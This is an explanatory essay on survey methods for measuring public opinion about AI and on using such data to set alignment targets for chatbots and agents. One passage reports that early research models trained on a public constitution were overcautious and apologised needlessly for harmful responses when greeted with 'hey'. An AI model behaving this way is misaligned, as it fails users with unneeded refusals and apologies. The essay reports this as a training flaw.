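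The wish for caution seems to better explain answers about policy, because majorities ask for safety first even when surveys describe the systems very differently. Guessing better explains answers about dates, sentience and the exact form of a catastrophe. Neither explains a recent political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. A stable wish would not have grown by 19 points in one group, and new products that changed what people picture should have affected both. Perhaps liberals were reacting to who is in charge, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down and 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

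Pollsters could vary the description at random to test whether respondents are judging the system they imagine or expressing a general wish for caution. Some respondents might read about a superintelligence that only answers scientists' questions, and others about one that runs companies by itself. If people are judging the system they imagine, the two groups' answers should differ a lot. Similar answers would fit a general wish for caution, but also inattention. To distinguish between these, a third group could read that independent scientists had shown the system to be safe and controllable, which should reassure people who want caution but not affect the answers of people who weren't reading. Asking a fourth group about an invented technology would show how much of the caution is specific to AI.

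Repeat interviews would help here too. If someone pictured an android in March and a chatbot in September but wanted companies to wait both times, the picture can't have mattered much to their answer.

Survey questions about caution should also include a tradeoff that matters to respondents. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about safety rules "even if" they slow development, but slower development is not a sacrifice for the 64% of Americans who already think AI is developing too fast. In the 2025 poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, so a pollster could ask them how many years they would wait for a cure for the sake of safety.

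## Ways to fix or record what respondents picture

Because respondents picture different things, a pollster can tell them what "AI" means before the question or ask them afterward what they had in mind. Providing a definition makes the answers easier to compare, but people then judge the pollster's idea of AI instead of their own. A follow-up question leaves the original question unchanged, but it takes time and someone has to sort the answers.

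### Leaving AI undefined

The least controlling option is to give no definition of AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which researchers from Google and Ipsos ran in July 2019. They left AI undefined so that the survey would resemble real-world settings, where people hear about AI without a definition.

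A pilot with 1,300 Americans a year earlier gave some evidence that a definition would make little difference. One version of the survey defined AI and the other did not, and later answers were similar. This result appears in a footnote without figures, so it is hard to say how large a difference the pilot could have missed. A general definition may also not change what people picture, since someone who reads that AI is a machine doing intelligent things can still think of a robot.

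The cost of leaving the term open becomes clear when comparing countries. Among people who had heard of AI, 51% in India expected it to be mostly good for society, compared with 23% in South Korea and 21% in the United States. Indians may expect more from the same technology, or they may have a different technology in mind. South Koreans often mentioned AI assistants and home automation, so they at least seem to have had fairly everyday systems in view. (The Indian figure has other problems too, since online panels there lean towards city dwellers and are known for agreeable answers.)

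Kelley and colleagues asked people to describe AI in their own words and to list examples of how it is used today, which could help show what respondents pictured. They also asked what feelings the phrase brought to mind and compared those feelings with expectations. Of the people who sounded excited, 49% thought AI would be mostly good for society, compared with 13% of those who sounded worried. The paper doesn't report the same comparison between people who described robots and people who described software, which would have shown whether their different pictures of AI went with different answers.

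### Giving examples

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents each read five examples of AI, drawn at random from a list of fourteen, before saying whether they supported developing it. The list, given in Appendix B, includes blocking spam, detecting plagiarism, running warehouses and predicting what people will buy.

Because the examples were drawn at random, an analyst can test the effect of each one. Each was shown to 5 in 14 of the 2,000 respondents, or about 714 people. If the 714 who read about diagnosing diseases were more favourable to AI than the rest, the example must have made them so, because only chance decided who read it. Given the spread of answers, this comparison would usually detect a difference of 0.16 points on the five-point scale but usually miss one of 0.05. A fixed list, such as the speech and pictures in Pew's old explanation, allows no such test because everyone reads the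 same examples.

But the draw only allows comparisons between examples on the list. All fourteen were things AI already did, most of them useful, and none was a weapon or a driverless car. An analyst could learn that mentioning diagnosis makes people more favourable than mentioning spam filters does, but not whether the list as a whole made people more favourable, because everyone was shown at least one example.

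Examples also teach respondents what counts as AI. Two of the fourteen were about predicting what people will buy or watch, and about 60% of respondents would have read at least one of these. Most of those asked earlier in the survey had not classed such software as AI. Some respondents therefore learned that it counts as AI just before they judged AI, and their answers may differ from those of a public that has not seen the examples.

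### Ruling things out

The Swiss surveys of 2022 and 2023 went further and told respondents what AI is not. In the primer that Baumann and colleagues wrote, AI is "computer software that learns from data" and can then make decisions or predictions. Six kinds of example follow:

- digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri
- systems that enable self-driving cars
- personalised recommendations, such as Amazon's
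- systems that control robots
- systems that moderate social media, for instance by detecting hate speech
- facial recognition, for instance to control access to a building

The primer then limits AI to systems in use today and "their obvious further developments". It excludes "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, the robots of *I, Robot* and HAL 9000 from *2001*. It ends with a request that respondents base their answers on this understanding.

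This should help respondents who would otherwise picture a killer robot when answering a question about loans, but Baumann and colleagues could not confirm that it worked. They checked attention with a question about favourite colours that told people to tick red and green whatever they preferred, and dropped everyone who failed. This can screen out people who don't read instructions, but it doesn't show what the remaining respondents pictured.

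They also worry that the word "unrealistic" discouraged concern. A respondent who fears superhuman AI has just learned that the researchers consider such systems far-fetched, and may tone down her other answers to avoid looking foolish. The film examples could also reduce concern, because almost any loan software seems harmless compared with HAL 9000. Both effects would make the Swiss seem more accepting of AI than they are. If the effects were equally strong in both years, they would not distort the measured change from one year to the other.

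Respondents may have taken the same words to cover different technologies each time, though. In early 2022, few people would have thought of a program that writes essays as an obvious further development of Siri. By summer 2023, 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT. The exclusion would be even harder to reuse in 2026, when most Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Baumann and colleagues recommend that future studies compare several definitions or let people answer with their own idea of AI.

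A recent American panel study defines AI differently. IWM Tübingen, a research institute in Germany, planned six surveys of the same people, recruited through Prolific, about two months apart. The questionnaire for the third survey, *AI Trends_Wave3*, defines AI as language-based systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, together with Siri and Alexa. Only Siri and Alexa are also on the Swiss list. The retired machinist's welding robot would fit the Swiss definition but not the Tübingen one.

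The Tübingen researchers also ask each user to name a favourite AI system, and the software inserts that name into later questions, so one person rates how trustworthy ChatGPT is and another rates Alexa. This leaves little doubt about what a user is judging, but people are likely to rate their favourite more highly than other systems. Respondents who don't yet use AI rate "AI systems" in general, so comparing them with users would mix a difference in experience with a difference in what they rated. People who neither use AI systems nor are open to using them can't take part, so the study is a poor guide to how the whole public feels.

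### Asking about named uses

Pollsters can also ask about particular uses of AI instead of AI in general. The best-known example is a pair of British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) surveyed 4,010 adults from a probability sample in November and December 2022. The researchers gave a general definition of AI but asked about 17 uses, each with its own description. To keep the survey to about 20 minutes, they showed each person nine of the 17. They asked separately how beneficial and how concerning each use was, so nobody had to choose between the two.

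Opinions varied by use. Nine in ten people thought using AI to detect cancer risk from a scan was beneficial, while 72% were concerned about driverless cars and 71% about autonomous weapons. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for ten of the 17 uses, concerns outweighed benefits for five, and two were about even. A single question about AI would have left each respondent to decide which use to think about.

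OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks into the first survey's fieldwork, and the list of uses soon looked dated. It included smart speakers and healthcare chatbots, but no general-purpose chatbot. The second survey, Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), cut the list to eight uses. It kept six, including cancer detection, driverless cars and facial recognition by police, and added general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots. It dropped eleven, among them robot vacuum cleaners, targeted advertising and autonomous weapons. The survey included 3,513 people in the UK and took place in autumn 2024.

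The six uses included in both surveys can be compared fairly. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of them in the first survey and three in the second. Views of the benefits barely changed, but concern grew, most noticeably about using AI to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits, where it rose from 44% to 59%. The two surveys used different panels, and the first left out Northern Ireland, but neither difference seems likely to explain a 15-point rise.

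Comparing the average for all 17 uses in 2022 with the average for all eight in 2024 would have shown a change even if nobody had changed their mind, because the later list dropped weapons and vacuum cleaners and added chatbots. The choice of uses also affects which countries look sceptical. Baumann and colleagues note that the Swiss seemed much more negative than the British in 2022, but the Swiss survey covered only weighty decisions, such as releasing prisoners, whereas the British list included virtual assistants and climate simulations.

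Naming a use specifies the task more precisely than the system that performs it. Only 18% of people in the second British survey had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so most were judging a system they had just read about for the first time. As in Switzerland, the system respondents imagined may have changed between the surveys. Anyone who wants to know how people react to the term "AI" itself still needs to ask the general question.

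### Asking people what they had in mind

The alternative is to leave the attitude question as it is and record what respondents pictured. The simplest way is to ask an open question straight afterwards, such as "What kind of AI were you thinking of when you answered?" Respondents can then mention things the pollster never considered, or say they had nothing particular in mind. The open question comes second because a respondent who has to name a system first will probably keep it in mind when answering the attitude question.

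Sorting the answers is the expensive part. Kelley and colleagues used 92 codes for the feelings people mentioned and needed specialist coders for each language. Language models can now do much of this work. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked a model to summarise why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay in the United States and to estimate how common each reason was. The model named the reasons well but judged their frequency badly. It rated family and humanitarian concerns as more common than the lack of a criminal record, although 14% of people mentioned the first and 49% the second. Labelling the answers one at a time worked much better, and only four of the 300 labels checked were clearly wrong. A pollster with thousands of answers about robots and chatbots should have the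 model label each one and then count the labels.

A closed question is even cheaper, because the answers need no coding. After the attitude question, respondents could choose what they mainly had in mind from a list such as chatbots, robots, recommendations, cameras that recognise faces, something else, or nothing in particular. The results are easy to compare between years. But a list can suggest things respondents weren't picturing. Someone who felt only vaguely uneasy when she answered the attitude question may see "robots" on the list and decide that she must have meant those.

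Both kinds of follow-up rely on respondents remembering what they were thinking a few seconds earlier, and some respondents will choose whatever best justifies the answer they gave. A pollster can at least keep the follow-up from affecting the main result by asking it after the main question.

### Interviews by chatbot

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, as a good human interviewer would. If someone says "robots", it can ask which robots and where they come from. Second Raven used this method to find out whether people were thinking about themselves or society. Austin and colleagues estimate that the computing for each interview costs less than a cent, so the main expense is respondents' time.

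They tested the method on 2,243 American adults in December 2024, using questions about immigration and trade tariffs. They assigned people at random to five groups:

- One group answered only the two closed questions.
- Another also had to type a reply to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- A third talked to a chatbot after each closed question.
- A fourth talked to it before each one.
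- The last group had only the chatbot interviews.

The researchers told the chatbot to ask at most three follow-up questions, but it sometimes asked more. Everyone who had answered the closed questions got them again later in the survey.

In the interviews, people wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than in the typed replies, more than doubling the total. They also gave, on average, 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The survey took a median of about 14 minutes for people who started with the chatbot, compared with six or seven for those who only answered closed questions, but satisfaction hardly fell.

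The interviews also slightly polarised later answers. The researchers measured how much each answer's distance from the middle of a seven-point scale changed when they asked again. Compared with people who had no follow-up, those who had explained themselves to the chatbot moved outwards by an average of 0.064 extra steps on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs.

*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary from IDEA at The Ohio State University, the institute behind the study, presents this as an effect of the chatbot. The full results are less clear. After the plain "why" question, answers moved outwards by 0.057 and 0.024 steps. Chance could explain both shifts, but they are close enough to the chatbot's that simply having to defend an opinion may be responsible. A pollster who replaces the chatbot with a text box might still have the problem.

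A larger effect appeared when the chatbot came first. People who discussed immigration with it before answering were 0.35 points more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, but there was no such shift on tariffs. This is a good reason to put any interview after the most important question, and to be wary of comparing answers given after an interview with those from surveys without one.

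Using a chatbot to interview people about AI raises a further difficulty that didn't arise with tariffs, because the interviewer is itself an example of AI. A respondent who has just had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot will very likely think of chatbots when answering the next question, and perhaps think better of them. Of the participants who talked to the chatbot, 470 left a positive comment afterwards and 126 criticised it. To measure this effect, a pollster could have human interviewers ask a random part of the sample the same follow-up questions.

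### Changing the wording without losing the trend

A pollster who adds or drops a primer on AI can no longer compare the results directly with earlier surveys. To fix this, the pollster can use both versions in the same survey, each with a random half of the sample. Any difference between the halves beyond chance comes from the primer, and the pollster can subtract that difference when measuring the trend.

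Suppose a polling firm has asked an open question about AI for years and adds a primer in 2026. The invented figures below show the share of people who are concerned.

| Survey | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | Not asked |
| 2026, random halves | 52% | 46% |
| 2027 | 55% (estimated) | 49% |

By splitting the sample in 2026, the firm learns that concern rose by two points and that the primer lowers the figure by six. If it had switched everyone to the new wording that year, it would have reported a fall in concern from 50% to 46%. In 2027 the firm asks only the new version and gets 49%. Adding back the six points gives an estimate of 55% on the old wording, so the firm can continue its trend line.

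The estimate is less precise than an ordinary poll result. With 1,700 people in each half, the six-point effect has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and that error carries over to every converted figure. The effect can also change. A primer that mentions chatbots might make a big difference while many people still think of robots, but little difference once most people already think of chatbots. The firm would need to repeat the split every few years, and preferably after any event as big as ChatGPT's release.

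Pew dropped its explanation of AI in 2026. A split sample, with some respondents given the old wording and others the new, would have shown whether the change produced that year's two-point rise in concern or hid a larger one.

Dreksler and colleagues recommend that regular surveys keep a core of unchanged questions and rotate others as new issues come up. In Germany, a similar project called MeMo:KI surveyed about a thousand people a month on AI between 2020 and 2024. Few other countries survey people about AI so often.

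### A design for a small budget

A pollster with room for only a few extra questions could do the following with a probability sample of 2,000 people:

1. Ask the usual general question first, with the usual wording and no primer.
2. Follow it immediately with a closed question about what people mainly had in mind, including "nothing in particular" and "not sure".
3. Ask whether they were thinking mostly about their own life, about society, or about both.
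4. Ask about four named uses, keeping three the same every year and changing the fourth.

Pew's open-ended answers from 2026 could supply the options for the second question. Every other year, a few hundred people could get an open-ended version instead, so that the pollster can update the options as new products appear. The pollster would need to split the sample between two wordings only when changing the general question.

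This would probably add a minute or two to the survey, and it would let the pollster separate how much of a change in the total came from a shift in what people picture and how much came from changed views. It would work better for common pictures than for rare ones. If 29% of people think of chatbots and 8% think of robots, as in Pew's survey, the sample would contain about 580 of the first group and 160 of the second. Concern would have to rise by about six points between two years in the chatbot group, and by about eleven in the robot group, before the pollster could rule out chance.

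This question would still miss some of what respondents picture. A man who thought of both ChatGPT and a police camera would have to pick one. Two women who both tick "chatbots" and "society" could have different worries, one about translators' jobs and the other about pupils who no longer write their own essays. And because respondents choose their own pictures, a gap between the chatbot group and the robot group wouldn't show how the robot group's answers would change if they thought of chatbots instead. To find that out, the pollster would have to assign examples at random, as Zhang and Dafoe did, but those answers would no longer show what people think of AI when nobody has told them what it is.

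## Using opinion data to set alignment targets

An alignment target is the set of values, rules or preferences that developers train an AI system to follow, or that a law requires it to follow. If a developer sets a target from survey answers, misunderstanding what respondents pictured can lead to mistakes in a product that millions of people use, as well as a misleading chart.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) divide aligning AI with human values into three steps: finding out what people value, reconciling their answers into a target, and training a model on it. Some companies publish their targets. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as its "north star for intended behavior". Anthropic uses a written constitution for its Claude models and, in the version published in *Claude's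 Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to be very helpful while also being honest and caring about the world.

Public opinion can inform decisions about how a particular model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question. It can also inform decisions about how fast companies should develop AI and who should control it. Dreksler and colleagues urge caution about basing decisions on survey findings. How much caution is needed depends on the decision, because a rule for a chatbot requires opinions about that chatbot, while the pace of development concerns a whole industry.

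### An argument in four premises

Suppose most respondents agree with a statement about what AI should do. The argument for training a model to comply with it runs as follows:

1. The answers express preferences about how a system should behave.
2. The system that respondents had in mind is the one whose target the developer is setting.
3. Respondents would keep their preferences after learning what the system does.
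4. The developer can combine different people's preferences into one instruction.

Therefore, the system's target should follow the answers.

The conclusion also assumes that developers should do what the public wants. People who would rather leave the matter to experts or elected governments could dispute this, but even those who accept it need all four premises to reach the conclusion.

### Feelings, forecasts and wishes

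Many poll answers don't express a preference about how a system should behave. Pew's finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI describes a feeling, and a developer can't tell from it what to change. An expectation that AI will destroy jobs is a forecast, so a chatbot can't follow it as an instruction.

Statements with "should" in them look more promising, though some are about what someone other than the chatbot should do. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works to give the public a say in AI, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. One proposal was to keep people with criminal records from using AI. This rule governs who may use the product, so a company could adopt it without changing what the chatbot writes.

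Other answers may be about the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries in 2025. According to its *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Someone asked whether they trust "AI" could have either in mind. If they distrust the company, making its chatbot more polite probably wouldn't address their concern.

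### What human oversight would require of four systems

The hardest premise to establish from a general survey is that respondents pictured the right system. Most people would probably agree with the statement "AI should not decide without human oversight", but what it requires depends on the system.

Baumann and colleagues describe two common forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person keeps the main authority over each decision. With a human on the loop, the system decides, but a person supervises and can step in. The table applies both forms to four systems, using a strict version of the first in which a person approves everything.

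| System | A person approves every decision | A person supervises and can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | A worker confirms each turn and each lift | A supervisor watches several robots and can stop them |
| Film recommender | Staff approve each film before a viewer sees it on the list | Staff check samples, and viewers can reset their recommendations |
| Chatbot | An employee reads each reply before the user does | The company reviews some conversations |
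| Software agent | The user confirms each step, such as opening a file or sending an email | The agent works alone, and the user can interrupt it |

The retired machinist pictures a robot, so by "oversight" he probably means a stop button and someone near enough to press it. This safeguard costs little and could prevent a colleague from losing an arm.

The same statement could be very expensive to follow if applied to a film recommender. Suppose a service recommends 50 films a night to each of ten million viewers, which makes 500 million recommendations. An employee who checked one every second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so the service would need more than 17,000 people every night to check them all. Alternatively, the viewer might count as the human overseer because she chooses what to watch, in which case the recommender would already comply.

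Chatbots pose a different problem. If an employee has to read each reply, strangers will see what users write about their marriages and their health. If the user counts as the overseer, the rule again changes nothing, even for a patient who asks about a dose of medicine and can't check the answer.

For a software agent, the important question is which steps need permission. A person who asks an agent to book a holiday would presumably want it to check before paying, but not before opening each hotel's website. A stop button is less useful here than on a robot, because the agent may have sent the money before anyone looks.

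A developer could interpret "oversight" differently for each system, but most of the alignment target would then come from the developer's judgment rather than from the survey.

Legislators face the same problem. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, with measures that depend on the risk. Legislators can write a general duty like this because regulators and courts will later work out what it means for a particular system. No regulator or court does this for a model during training, although its developers can add more detailed rules.

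Survey answers are much more useful to a developer when the questions name the system. For the sixth Global Dialogues survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 people from around 70 countries about AI agents. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this makes them slower. Of those who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important.

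A developer could reasonably conclude from the survey that its agent should ask before paying for things. But the results don't show whether the agent should ask before spending two dollars on a bus ticket. Hardly any respondents had let AI handle their money, so most had to imagine what it would be like.

### A constitution for a chatbot

The 2023 experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, also told participants what they were judging. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used a website called Polis, where they could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own.

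The 1,002 participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) were American adults whom a survey company chose to match the population on age, gender, income and region. To qualify, they had to say they had recently discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, many statements were confused or off-topic.

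The filter must have made participants more likely to picture a chatbot, but it also narrowed the part of the public they represented. Huang and colleagues assumed that the bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product requires much less exposure than having both talked and read about it.

Even with the filter and a clear invitation, some participants seem to have had other machines in mind. They proposed that AI should never control humans, have no ambition to rule them and not wish to eradicate them. One of the organisers' 21 example statements was that the AI shouldn't threaten humanity, but none mentioned ruling or eradicating anyone. Under the final constitution, the model should prefer the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". Another principle closely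 follows the first law of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

These principles also make sense for chatbots, so participants may not have been picturing a film robot. A chatbot can manipulate people, and one that ignores a suicidal user could let that person come to harm "through inaction", in the words of Asimov's law. Some participants may also have been thinking of much more powerful future chatbots.

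The effect of such principles on training is less clear. The method presents a model with a prompt and two possible replies, and a second model picks the reply that better fits a given principle. If the prompt asks for a soup recipe, a principle against AI ruling humanity is likely to give no reason to prefer either reply. Anthropic says it probably made a mistake by using its existing prompts for the public constitution, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to them.

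Moderators dealt with other mismatches by deleting statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. The person who wrote it may have pictured a security camera or software that monitors bank transfers. An agent with access to email could report a crime, and people's answers about a chatbot would not settle whether it should.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The organisers merged similar statements and kept those with enough support, leaving 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

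Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. Public input can therefore change a model's behaviour. However, these were research models, and Claude continued to use the constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticises the 2026 constitution for leaving the company with the final say over Claude's values.

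### Ranking a model's answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge possible replies to specific prompts rather than general statements. The prompts were questions on which values differ. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. One reply came from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and a model wrote the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer.

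OpenAI then had another model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

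This method makes it almost certain that participants are judging the right kind of system, because the text they have to rank is in front of them. Even a participant who fears killer robots may be comparing four replies about universal basic income.

A respondent who ranks replies can judge only what the researchers show her. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all of them led to written replies. Researchers can't learn from her rankings how she would want an agent to handle her bank account. They also can't learn whether she thinks companies should build such models at all, because none of the four replies gives her a way to object to building them.

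Researchers also have to turn a participant's ranking into a rule. She might rank a reply first because it is neutral, short or kind, and each reason would lead to a different rule. Her written explanation helps, but OpenAI did not check with participants whether its proposed rules captured what they meant.

Some effects of a chatbot appear only across many replies. A persuasive message written for one voter may look harmless, but a million of them, each tailored to its reader, could distort an election. OpenAI considered such risks in its internal review, partly because participants had judged each prompt separately. It did not adopt a proposal to allow tailored political content, although participants supported it.

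A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tried to learn more about people's reasons for preferring a reply. It published about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 of the prompts. Participants in the 2025 study had rated suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and written some of their own. These criteria show why people might prefer a reply, but each applies to one prompt. For example, someone who wants statistics in an answer about basic income may not want them in an answer about grief.

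| Procedure | Participants | What they judged | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues) | 1,002 American adults familiar with generative AI | Statements about how a chatbot should behave | A research model trained on the public's principles |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four replies to each prompt | Changes to the Model Spec |
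| CoVal (Hitzig and colleagues) | Mostly the same data, plus a test with 982 people | Criteria for replies to particular prompts | Public data for scoring models |
| Sixth Global Dialogues survey (Collective Intelligence Project) | 1,000 people from around 70 countries | Questions about AI agents | Findings for an industry forum on agents |

That forum, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened with Meta, PayPal and other companies, brings thousands of people together to discuss how agents should act. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a later Global Dialogues survey, which was about policy, as a collaboration with the Windfall Trust on how to share the wealth that AI creates. The survey's answers could inform a tax but not what a chatbot should say.

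### Preferences that may not last

A person can picture the right system and still change their mind on seeing it work. Anthropic ran into this problem while training its two models. The first versions put too much weight on avoiding harm, and a model might respond to "hey" by apologising for its earlier inappropriate and harmful responses. The people who had voted for a harmless chatbot presumably hadn't wanted needless apologies. They had also voted for a helpful chatbot, but nobody had asked them how much helpfulness they would give up to make it harmless.

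Huang and colleagues suggest that future studies could show participants examples of a model's behaviour to help them connect an abstract principle with its results. The preference for agents that ask permission needs the same kind of check, because someone who wants to approve every important step may feel differently after the thirtieth request in a morning. Or they may start clicking "yes" without reading, in which case the agent would still follow their stated preference but they would no longer be overseeing it.

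Some evidence suggests that preferences carry over to new replies. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank further replies to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted both groups' choices about equally well. The test was fairly easy, because the new replies were versions of ones people had already liked. It also didn't show anyone what happens when millions of users get similar replies.

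OpenAI mentions that its participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. A man who prefers the more explicit of two stories may still want a strict rule once he remembers that his daughter uses the same chatbot. It would be hard to say which is his real preference, but each would give a developer a different target.

### Combining preferences into one instruction

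Collective Constitutional AI used a demanding method to combine votes. Software divided the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion and scored each statement as follows:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.72, which it would reach if roughly 85% of each group agreed. The method protects the smaller group. Suppose three-quarters of the participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 70% in B has 89% support overall but scores only 0.67, so it fails. Another with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes, although fewer people agree with it.

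The organisers chose this cutoff because it gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. This made training easier, but it has little to do with how much agreement a rule should have.

The method leaves gaps where people disagree. One example statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't settle the question. But a chatbot will have to respond to questions about vaccination and gun laws.

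People can agree on principles that conflict. The public constitution has one principle favouring the response most likely to answer questions "without filter" and another forbidding advice on unlawful acts. These call for opposite responses when a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

A high score can also hide disagreement about what a statement means. Almost everyone might agree that AI should never control people. But those who picture robots may want a limit on physical force, while those who picture a social media feed may want it to stop keeping them up at night, and no single instruction would satisfy both groups.

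CoVal handles conflicts between participants' criteria by keeping two versions of its data. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Participants favoured both leaving out religious commentary and including the relevant Islamic context. The full version keeps both criteria. The shorter version, which has at most four compatible criteria per prompt, includes a neutral tone and cited facts but doesn't mention religion.

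In the test with new replies, individual participants preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched about three-quarters of the comparisons in the crowd's average ranking. Combined criteria can therefore describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but predict an individual user's preferences poorly. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

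Every method of combining votes requires such choices. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that possible values vary so widely that efforts to align AI with the public can fall short of democratic legitimacy. This seems a good reason to publish the choices, as Anthropic did, and to avoid calling the result "what the public wants".

### The pace and control of AI

The polls that make headlines are mostly relevant to how societies should govern AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research reports on a September survey of a probability sample of 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

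About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to do the same for protecting workers. Only about half wanted it to give high priority to promoting innovation.

Respondents evidently had different things in mind. The truck driver who pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate also brought up *The Terminator* when Ortutay and Sanders interviewed him. They also interviewed a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments and worries about its effects on children. Both could want human control of AI, but he might mean a driver in every cab, while she might mean limits on what a chatbot can say to a 13-year-old.

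For the share of adults saying "too fast" to fall from 64% to half, a net 14% of all adults would have to change their answer once they pictured the systems that a slowdown would affect. That is more than one in five of those who said "too fast." For support for human control to fall to half, about three in eight supporters would have to change their minds. Both majorities are probably safe, but the majority of Republicans who said "too fast" is not, because a shift of four points would eliminate it.

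The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what respondents want slowed down, or for how long. They could mean training new models, building data centres or using chatbots in schools, and they could want a delay of six weeks or ten years.

A larger survey suggests that people who want more caution may prefer other remedies to a slowdown. For its Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's panel in late 2025. Respondents chose up to three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. The most common choices were legal liability for AI companies (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%), while 27% chose slowing development for safety. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the AP-NORC poll, because this survey took place ten months earlier and used a volunteer panel. Still, people can think AI is moving too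 fast without making a slowdown their priority.

### Opinions about AI as a whole

A defender of general surveys could argue that some preferences apply to every kind of AI. A respondent may want somebody to be responsible when a robot injures a worker, when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and when an agent empties a bank account. If so, it hardly matters which of these systems the respondent pictured when answering.

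The Anthropic Public Record provides a rough test of whether opinions about AI depend on experience with it. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they presumably had a more realistic picture of current products than most people. Of these heavy users, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. Their views on how heavily it should be involved in eight areas, including privacy and child safety, were also nearly the same as the public's. But they were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped, so opinions about pace may depend more on experience. The test is rough because heavy users also differ from other people in age, sex and education.

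People may also be right to judge AI as a whole. The same language model can power a chatbot and an agent, and a decision to slow its development would affect both. People don't need to understand either product to have a legitimate opinion about who should control an industry that could change their jobs, their children's schooling and their electricity bills. Voters judge banking and nuclear power in much the same way. Leaving AI undefined, as AP-NORC did, is therefore less of a flaw in a poll about national priorities than it would be in a survey about a chatbot's replies.

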